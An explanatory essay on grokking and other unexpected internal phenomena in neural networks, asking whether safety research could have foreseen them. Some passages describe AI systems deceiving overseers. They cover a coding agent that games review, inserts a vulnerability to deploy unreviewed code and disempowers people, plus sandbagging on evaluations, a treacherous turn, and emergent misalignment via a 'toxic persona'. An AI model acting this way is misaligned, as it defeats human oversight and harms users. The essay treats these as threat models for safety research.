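# Unanticipated Internal Phenomena in Neural Networks and Their Relevance to Alignment

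## What are internal phenomena, and what would it mean to foresee one?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that no person chose. Its developers specify an architecture, which fixes how the numbers combine, and a training procedure, which adjusts them until the network does well on its examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and in almost all cases they don't. An internal phenomenon is a regularity in those mechanisms, during training or afterwards, that nobody put there on purpose.

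AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Much of its work begins by imagining how a system could do harm. Four findings about trained networks surprised the researchers who discovered them: grokking, attention sinks, massive activations, and the persona features behind emergent misalignment. Whether safety researchers could have foreseen them depends on what these phenomena are and on what counts as foreseeing one.

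### Inside a transformer

A network contains two kinds of numbers, *weights* and *activations*. The network learns the weights during training and then uses the same ones for every input. It computes the activations from the weights as it processes a particular input, so they differ from sentence to sentence.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and neither part replaces the vector it receives. It adds to it. If h is a token's vector on entry, the layer computes

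h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. (These lines leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors.) The running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a channel that all the components share: at any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have written. So a number that one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

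Attention moves information between tokens. An attention module consists of several *heads*, and each head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of each token it can attend to, which gives a score for each one. In a model that generates text, these are the token itself and those before it. The head divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in the key vector, and a function called softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by another set of trained weights and adds it to the token's residual stream. Because the attention weights must sum to one, a head cannot give every token a weight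 of zero.

The MLP works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back. Barez and colleagues report that MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts, while attention moves information between tokens.

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller dataset, which developers use to turn the text predictor into an assistant that refuses to explain bomb-making. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, describes two common kinds of fine-tuning data: example answers for the model to imitate, and pairs of answers with the better one labelled. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning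 has a rather shallow effect compared with pre-training. One group it cites argues that fine-tuning only puts a thin wrapper around abilities the model already has. Anyone who held that view had little reason to expect a small fine-tuning dataset to change a model's whole character.

### Reading activations, and changing them

Reading a network one neuron at a time usually works poorly because a single neuron, a unit whose activation we can observe, tends to respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, which Barez and colleagues call a hypothesis, is *superposition*: the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another.

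A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on activations they have collected from the first. It converts each activation vector into a very long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction the SAE has learned, and each α is that direction's strength in the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few non-zero strengths. Researchers then look at the texts where a direction is strong and, if the texts have something in common, name the direction after it. Such a direction is called a *feature*. The name is a guess, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may have no causal role or be illusory.

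Researchers usually check the guess by *steering*. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations, so that h becomes h + cφ, and compare what the model then writes with what it wrote before. If adding a supposed sarcasm direction produces sarcastic answers and subtracting it produces earnest ones, the direction has at least some causal effect on sarcasm. It may not be the model's only representation of sarcasm, though. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in places nobody has found yet.

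### The four findings

Grokking is when a network starts to generalise to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports this in networks trained on small algorithmic datasets, where performance on unseen examples could rise from chance to perfect well after overfitting.

An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention although its content is irrelevant. If a different word comes first, the attention heads still attend to it. *Massive activations* are a few activations that are far larger than the rest. They appear in fixed dimensions of the residual stream and only on a few tokens.

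*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces it to *persona features*, each of which represents a type of character and shifts many of a model's traits at once. The researchers labelled the most effective one a "toxic persona".

Researchers found these phenomena in different ways. Power and colleagues saw grokking in test results, and the internal explanation came later. Emergent misalignment also appeared first in what fine-tuned models wrote. Researchers then looked for a cause with SAEs and steering, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the search to four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers saw sinks and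 massive activations directly in the attention weights and activations, without an outward sign to prompt the search.

Barez and colleagues make a matching distinction between methods. Behavioural work treats the model as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs, while mechanistic work examines the computation in between. Foreseeing grokking or emergent misalignment could therefore mean predicting the behaviour or the mechanism behind it. Someone who predicted that fine-tuning on bad code would make a model broadly misaligned would not necessarily have predicted the persona features behind it.

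### Starting from the harm

*Scenario-based safety analysis* starts from a described way in which an AI system could cause harm and derives from it what to test, prevent or study. With most technologies, engineers can instead release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Shah and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't work for harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, because waiting for the first one would be too dangerous.

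Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that is trained to write code and rewarded for the number of its changes that go live after human programmers review them. The system learns the goal of getting changes deployed, which during training looks just like the goal of writing good code, and it learns to cut corners where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Its results are good, so the developers give it more permissions and less supervision. It then slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review, and floods the product with bad work. They call the general pattern *deceptive alignment*, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it.

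The scenario assumes a motive and some capabilities. The motive is the unintended goal, which can come from a flawed reward, training data that fit several goals equally well, or both. The model also needs to know relevant facts about its own situation, such as how its developers deploy and oversee it ("situational awareness"), work out that hiding its goal is useful, and act subtly enough that nobody catches it. A developer can test for each of these capabilities. If the model fails the tests, the developer has an argument that it could not carry out the scenario even if it had the motive, which Shah and colleagues call an inability safety case.

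A model with the assumed motive would have a reason to fail the first test on purpose, so the evaluators must also test for deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*. Shah and colleagues suggest comparing several ways of drawing out a model's abilities, because some are harder for the model to defeat. A model can defeat reinforcement learning by never trying the behaviour that would earn the reward. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on correct answers, is much harder to defeat.

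This is current industry practice. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and identifying the minimum set of capabilities each path requires. One lower threshold, for stealth and situational awareness, closely follows the story above. A model reaches it when, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", and the company then periodically assesses the remaining risk. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also puts threat modelling before capability assessment, and a later section of the chapter covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

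Shah and colleagues group risks by the defences that would work against them and state that they don't focus on concrete pathways to harm, so it would be unfair to call DeepMind's whole plan scenario-based. However, they leave out the science of deep learning and generalisation, the field that studies grokking. They say such areas are not yet mature enough for them to be confident of their value, and that they would welcome evidence to the contrary.

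People can reason from a harm to a capability to a test without describing what the activations look like. This reasoning can still help them find internal phenomena. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between taking a network apart to ask what the pieces do and starting with a concept to look for the pieces that correspond to it. A worry about hidden goals fits the second approach well, since it supplies the concept. It is harder to think of a story of harm that would have led someone to measure attention on the first token.

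### What counts as foresight

Four verdicts are possible for each finding. A *specific forecast* is a statement made before the finding that describes it closely enough to be checked against it. For grokking, this would be a statement such as "if you keep training a small network on modular addition long after it gets every training example right, its accuracy on unseen examples will jump". A *general forecast* names only the class to which the finding belongs, such as "training will generalise in odd ways". An *earlier sighting* is a record of the same phenomenon, under another name or in another field, from before it became known. It isn't a forecast, but it means that a well-read person could have known about the phenomenon. The verdict is *none* when nobody has found a forecast or an earlier sighting, though one may still exist.

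Scenario-based analysis deserves credit for a forecast only if the forecast follows from a story about harm, or if the story leads to an experiment that would have exposed the phenomenon. If a physicist had derived grokking from the equations of learning, grokking would have been foreseeable, but scenario-based analysis would deserve no credit for it.

Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether a result was foreseeable, because results look obvious once people know them. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that did modular addition with a Fourier method. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, but a mathematician who hears of it now may well find it the natural choice. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code could also have had several plausible results. The model might have learned only to write insecure code, as the evidence for shallow fine-tuning would suggest.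 It might have become a worse programmer in general, or become broadly malicious. Somebody could have explained any of these outcomes afterward as the expected one. The only protection is to count only what people wrote down before the finding, and to interpret it as it was meant then, without reading later terms into it.

The other danger is a forecast so broad that every outcome fits it. Suppose an experiment has twenty possible results, nineteen of them odd. Someone who predicts "something odd" will very probably be right, but has told the experimenter almost nothing about which of the nineteen to look for. Someone who puts 60% on one specific result runs a greater risk of being wrong, and deserves far more credit if that result occurs. We can fairly judge an old prediction by asking whether a reader at the time could have designed an experiment from it, and whether some result of that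 experiment would have counted against it. General forecasts can still be useful by this standard. A warning that fine-tuning may have side effects is reason enough to test a fine-tuned model on more than the task it was tuned for, even if the warning doesn't specify what the test will find.

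## How does a network that has memorised its examples come to learn the rule?

Power and colleagues found grokking in small transformers trained to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. Each table listed the results of one operation on two inputs. The operations were addition, subtraction, division, several polynomials and a few ways of combining two reorderings of five objects. Most were modulo 97, so the numbers ran from 0 to 96 and then started again at 0, like the hours on a clock. For each run, the researchers trained the network on a random share of the equations and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 12 comes after 11 only from the equations.

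In the leading example, a network was trained on half of the 9,312 equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training equations right in fewer than 1,000 optimisation steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). It showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to do as well on the equations it had never seen. Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorised the training equations and would never generalise.

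The length of the delay depends on how much data the network gets. On one of the reordering tasks, when the training share was around 25–30%, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%, while the time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With much larger shares, the two accuracy curves rose almost together. So grokking is typical of datasets that are only just big enough for the network to learn the rule. On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps even when it had memorised 95% of the equations.

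Power and colleagues also tried many changes to the training procedure. The most effective was *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions with small ones. With it, the network needed less than half as many examples as with most of the alternatives. However, the million-step run used no weight decay, which is a problem for any explanation that relies on weight decay.

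### Addition on a circle

When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers sometimes formed a ring. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the ring was for. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted the training pairs quickly but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

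The recovered algorithm places the numbers evenly around a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. Consecutive numbers are k places apart on the circle, so they are neighbours when k = 1 and two places apart when k = 2. Adding two numbers modulo p is the same as adding their angles, because a full turn returns to the start.

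The network's starting vectors supply the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention module and the MLP multiply them together in the combinations that school trigonometry gives for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then apply the same kind of identity to each possible answer c, which gives it the score

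cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

A cosine has its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and that happens only when c equals a + b modulo p. The network computes this cosine at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. The scores for every possible answer are:

| Answer c | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
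|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency k = 1 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency k = 2 | −0.22 | **1.00** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Both together | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1.00 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.62. With two, the right answer scores 2.00 and the highest-scoring wrong answers only 0.40, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. The extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is larger. At p = 113, the highest-scoring wrong answers would score 0.998 with a single frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

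The researchers tested this explanation in several ways. A sum of cosines at those five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and a single frequency explained most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss, a measure of error, much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. That last result would be hard to explain if the cosines were a side effect of some other computation.

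### Progress that the test score hides

Training lowers the loss, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The loss is near zero when the network is right and confident. During the long wait before grokking, the loss on the training and test pairs doesn't reveal much. Nanda and colleagues therefore built two *progress measures*, which are quantities computed from the network's internals. These measures change smoothly before the network's behaviour changes suddenly.

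*Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything from the output scores except the waves the algorithm needs at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do using only the rule. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies, and it measures how well the network could do from memory. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so deleting five has little effect on them.

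The two measures divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. The circuit for the rule forms gradually during the middle phase, although the test loss stays flat. Excluded loss rises in the same period, which means that the network increasingly depends on the rule even for the pairs it had memorised. The test loss drops only in the cleanup phase, as weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution.

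Nanda and colleagues wanted measures like these to warn of abrupt changes in larger models, but their own measures cannot yet do that. They had to know which frequencies the finished network used before they could calculate restricted loss for the unfinished one, and they say they cannot predict when the jump will come. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, even though the network performs only one arithmetic operation.

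### Why memorisation gives way

A network that already gets every training example right would seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it does have one, because weight decay adds a second term to what training minimises:

total loss = loss on the examples + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, the overall size of the weights, and α sets the strength of the decay. The first term never quite reaches zero, so the network can always reduce it a little by becoming more confident. That takes larger scores and usually larger weights, which the second term penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large scores from small weights. When one circuit memorises and another computes the rule, and both get the training examples right, training can lower the total by strengthening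 the more efficient circuit and letting the other shrink.

Grokking then needs three conditions: the network must have both a circuit that generalises and one that doesn't, the generalising one must be more efficient, and it must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues used a toy model made of two lookup tables of adjustable strength to check that these conditions are enough. When all three held, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the generalising table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the test loss fell at once, along with the training loss.

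The rule is more efficient because a circuit that computes the sum already handles each new example and can stay as it is. A circuit that memorises has to store something for each one, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows. Varma and colleagues tested both claims on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on pairs with random answers, so that these networks could only memorise, and selected others in which more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric circuit. For a fixed score, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the others did not.

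There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Below it, memorising is more efficient, even for a network that has already learned the rule. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network which had grokked would lose the ability to generalise if they kept training it on a small enough part of its own data, an effect they called *ungrokking*. When the remaining dataset was small enough, test accuracy did fall from perfect to nearly zero, even though the network saw only equations it was already answering correctly. The change was sharp, and it came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay, which they had also predicted. They found the same effect on other tasks.

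They also suggested that a network trained on a set close to the critical size might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and stop at a middling accuracy, which they called *semi-grokking*. They trained 200 networks on sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly did this, including one that levelled off at 83%. This is weaker support for their theory than ungrokking, partly because so few networks did it and partly because, as they say, the theory permits semi-grokking without requiring it.

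Ungrokking is about as clear a specific prediction as this field has produced. Varma and colleagues derived the result, including its dependence on dataset size, from a theory of how networks learn before they looked for it.

This explanation doesn't fully account for Power and colleagues' million-step run, which grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that it is incomplete. They guess that ordinary training by itself exerts some mild pressure towards the generalising circuit, and that weight decay adds to it. This would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker but can still happen without it.

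### Escape from the kernel regime

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, start from the other end and ask why the network fails to generalise at first. Their answer concerns the *kernel regime*. A kernel method predicts the answer for a new input x by comparing it with the training examples x₁, x₂ and so on:

prediction(x) = λ₁K(x, x₁) + λ₂K(x, x₂) + …

K is a measure of similarity that the method fixes before using any data, and training only sets the λs. A large network behaves very much like this early in training, because its weights move so little that its measure of similarity stays close to the one set by its random starting weights.

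For modular addition that measure is nearly useless. Random starting weights contain no information about the order of the numbers, so shuffling the numbers' labels would not change how well a network in the kernel regime performs. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a kernel method with this symmetry cannot reach a small error on modular addition unless it sees at least a fixed fraction of all possible examples, however large the modulus. They also prove that such a method can fit its training examples perfectly. Together, these results describe the first half of grokking, when the network fits its training examples but does poorly on new ones.

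For the second half, they add a very small penalty on the size of the largest weight, which eventually pulls the network out of the kernel regime. They prove that a network which fits its training data while keeping that weight small will generalise from a share of the examples that shrinks as p grows, roughly as 1/p when the task is to judge whether a given sum is right and as 1/p^(1/3) when the task is to pick the answer. In their experiments, the similarity measure barely moved until the network had fitted the training set, and then it changed drastically. Starting from smaller weights could remove the delay. The proofs apply to a simple two-layer network, and the evidence for transformers is only experimental.

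In both accounts, the network quickly finds a solution that fits the examples but fails elsewhere, and a pressure towards small weights then slowly moves it to a better one. This pressure may exist even without weight decay. Mohamadi and colleagues cite work suggesting that Adam, the training method used in the million-step run, limits the largest weights by itself. The proof covers only linear models, and its extension to networks like theirs is a conjecture.

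Each account also explains something that the other does not. Varma and colleagues list the slow development of generalising circuits among their unsolved puzzles, and the kernel results offer a reason for it in modular addition. The efficiency account explains why a network that ungroks goes back to memorising. Its escape from the kernel regime cannot explain this, because it happened long before.

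Both explanations may be too narrow. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already traced grokking to a difference in how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. Training loss is low for all weights above a certain size, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its examples immediately but do well on test data only much later, once its weights have shrunk into that range. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

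*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in Gaussian processes and linear regression, standard statistical methods that are not neural networks. A linear model has a fixed measure of similarity, so it has no kernel regime to leave. Miller and colleagues suggest that grokking may be possible in any model whose search for a solution trades off error against complexity. Varma and colleagues' account looks like one version of that idea, with the size of the weights as the measure of complexity.

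### One algorithm or several?

Nanda and colleagues studied one small design in detail, and other networks might solve the problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes how early evidence suggested that they do. Zhong and colleagues found networks that average the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of adding the angles. The midpoint lies in the direction of (a+b)/2, which is enough to identify the sum, but it moves towards the centre as a and b get further apart. Researchers called this algorithm the "pizza" and the original one the "clock", and one network could contain both.

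McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. In a trained network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. In the table above, k = 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, k = 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, and only 1 is in both groups.

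They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, on prime and composite moduli, and found that this description fitted all the architectures. They also derived a formula for how many randomly chosen frequencies a network needs, and the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the formula gives six frequencies for a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores at least 10% below the right one. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable starting vectors are an exception, because they learn every available frequency.

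Whether this makes the algorithm universal depends on how detailed a description one wants. The networks do share a general plan, and predictions based on it came true. But someone who wanted to edit a particular network would still need to know whether it used the "clock" or the "pizza" version of the algorithm.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, found more evidence in a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise from a random image. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model received images of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. It trained on 90% of the pairs. A pair and its reverse always went into the same set, so the model could not get a test answer by swapping the order of a training pair. It memorised first and generalised much later.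 Inside the model, they found a few frequencies and the same products of sines and cosines. When they used 256 different images of each letter, the model did the arithmetic early in the denoising and used the later steps to refine the letter's appearance.

### Do large language models grok?

Pre-training is very different from these experiments. A language model trains on most of its text about once, so it has no small training set to memorise by repetition, and there is no natural test set for each skill. Researchers have to construct substitutes for both, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

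Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters. They took 10,000 samples of its training text in each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry) and counted a sample as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint and tested it on benchmark questions. They report "local" grokking, in which the model begins to answer related benchmark questions correctly some time after it has memorised a group of texts, with a longer delay for texts it memorised later. They found no single moment at which the whole model grokked.

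OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Li and colleagues found that after memorisation, different texts took more similar routes through the experts, and each text's route changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Their measures of these two changes correlated with benchmark accuracy at between 0.92 and 0.99 in absolute value, far more consistently than the training loss did.

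These results are weaker than they look. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them consistently correctly, so each group was bound to show a jump at that point. They also concentrated on texts that the model memorised early, which leaves more room for a delay between memorising and generalising. The correlations use at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) adds that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pre-training alone caused the effect, and that Li and colleagues define grokking from the training loss without a held-out set.

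Muckatira and colleagues' own experiment is more tightly controlled and much smaller. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", where the model should assign the higher probability to the grammatical one. They then searched the training text for the key phrase from each pair. They counted a pair as exposed if either version of the phrase appeared word for word, and as unexposed otherwise.

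On five kinds of grammatical test, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on the exposed pairs than on the unexposed pairs. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the gap. A sixth test that met the entry criteria showed no delay, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

The delay seems real, but it may not be grokking. An unexposed pair is new only in its wording, since the model has been trained on the same grammar in many other sentences. The exposed phrases probably also contain more common words, which a model would learn sooner anyway, and the random splits don't control for that. The delay is also of a different size. Power and colleagues' network took about a thousand times as long to generalise as to memorise, whereas these models lagged by a few hundred steps.

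Varma and colleagues gave a reason to expect a less sudden change in realistic models. Their explanation of the sharp jump requires two distinct groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with nothing in between. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned.

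## Was grokking foreseeable, and what did it change for alignment?

Nobody seems to have made a specific forecast of grokking. Several lines of work came close, though, and they missed in different ways.

### Near misses in physics and machine learning

Around 1990, physicists applied statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of particles behave together, to simple neural networks. They found phase transitions, which are sudden changes like the freezing of water. Rubin and colleagues' *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) cites work by Gardner and Derrida (1988), Györgyi (1990), and Seung and colleagues (1992) as early examples in learning theory. Györgyi studied a network with weights limited to +1 or −1 that learned from the answers of another network of the same kind. Once it had enough examples per weight, its error on new examples suddenly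 dropped to zero.

That jump comes from adding examples. Györgyi's theory compares networks that have finished learning from datasets of different sizes, and it doesn't describe how long the learning takes. In grokking, the dataset stays the same and only the training time changes. The old result looks more like the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues linked to ungrokking than like the delayed generalization that surprised researchers.

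Barez and colleagues describe theoretical work by Saxe and colleagues, from 2014 onwards, on networks without the usual nonlinear steps. These networks can improve slowly for a long time before their test loss falls rapidly, because training passes near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat but not at a minimum. But a network stuck near a saddle point still has training errors to fix, unlike a network about to grok, which has almost none.

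Physicists studied grokking itself only after its discovery. Žunković and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, built two models simple enough to solve exactly and derived formulas for the probability of grokking and the distribution of grokking times. They also found a mathematical link between their models and the older theory of perceptrons, the simplest neural networks. So a physicist might have derived something like grokking much earlier if anyone had asked about the delay before generalisation. Physicists still disagree about what kind of transition it is. Rubin and colleagues argue that it is a first-order, or abrupt, transition in two-layer networks. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) argues that late, sharp generalisation is not enough to settle the question, and proposes varying the size of the system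 to rule out a smooth change.

The closest earlier observation is *double descent*, which Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) describes the model-wise version, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models get larger. Nakkiran and colleagues also found an epoch-wise version, in which test error follows the same pattern as a single network trains for longer. Someone who read this in 2019 had a reason to keep training a network that had overfitted, which is the experiment that reveals grokking. But they would have expected the network to recover from a temporary rise in test error, not to go from chance to perfect accuracy.

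Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of modular addition, was not convinced that grokking and double descent are the same phenomenon when a reader asked him. In epoch-wise double descent the test loss first falls, whereas in grokking it starts at the level of guessing and at first only gets worse. He guessed that both involve competition between memorising and generalising circuits. Double descent is therefore a related phenomenon that was observed before grokking. It also supports the general forecast that a network can keep learning after it overfits.

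### What safety researchers had written

Safety researchers had warned of abrupt changes before 2022, but they had other causes in mind. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed. The system turns because its circumstances change, with its motives staying the same, whereas grokking is a change in how a network computes its answers under constant circumstances. Bostrom also discussed very rapid gains in capability, but he expected them from systems that improve themselves.

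*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2019), is closer to grokking because it concerns training. They argued that training selects a network for its performance, so it may produce a network with a goal of its own that does equally well on the training data. Which goal it gets depends partly on biases in the training process, such as a bias towards simple solutions. They added that a network that understood it was in training might behave well only until training ended.

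The explanation of grokking is structured much like the 2019 argument. Two solutions fit the data, and a preference for small weights determines which one the network ends up using. The 2019 argument is therefore a general forecast that networks with equal scores can differ internally. A reader could have used it to design an experiment, such as training several networks to the same score and comparing them on unusual inputs. But it didn't mention delayed generalization, and it gave no reason to train one small network for a million steps. By the standard set out earlier, scenario-based analysis gets no credit for predicting grokking.

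Alignment research also deserves little credit for the follow-up. Nanda admitted that he took up the problem on holiday because he couldn't resist the puzzle, and worked out its relevance to alignment afterwards.

### The argument from phase changes

His argument appeared in Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), an online post that became the basis for Nanda and colleagues' 2023 paper. They use "phase change" more loosely than physicists do, to mean that a network's loss on some skill stays flat or falls slowly, then drops quickly and levels off. They claim that grokking is what a phase change looks like when data are scarce and something like weight decay favours simple solutions.

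Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on three more tasks, including adding five-digit numbers and continuing repeated stretches in random sequences. When the networks saw fresh examples at every step, the loss still dropped suddenly, but the training loss and test loss fell together. A network limited to 700 additions grokked. There are about ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so a network can grok after seeing a far smaller share of the possible examples than networks saw in the original experiments.

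Nanda and Lieberum suggest that the suddenness comes from parts that are useful only together. Their main example is the *induction head*, which helps a language model continue repeated text. One attention head records which token came before each token. Another uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Neither head helps much without the other, so at first training only weakly favors either. As one improves, the other becomes more useful, and progress speeds up. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' use of earlier text improved sharply at the same time, but the overall loss showed only a small bump.

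If most circuits form like this, the smooth loss curve of a large model is the sum of many small jumps, and a dangerous capability such as deception could also arrive in a jump. Developers who test a model at intervals during training are counting on it to try to deceive clumsily before it becomes good at it, and a jump could skip the clumsy stage.

Nanda and Lieberum called this highly speculative and raised the main objection themselves, which is that deception may depend on many circuits that form at different times, in which case it would develop gradually. They also thought that grokking itself was probably irrelevant to models like GPT-3, and meant only the wider claim about phase changes to apply to such models.

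The evidence on that wider claim is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, the whole answer is right only 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, the whole answer is right 60% of the time, so smooth improvement on each digit appears as a sharp rise in the score. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in the loss on single examples. Even a real jump in behaviour can come from gradual changes inside the model. Singh and colleagues found that many attention heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and that their combined effect produced the sharp change.

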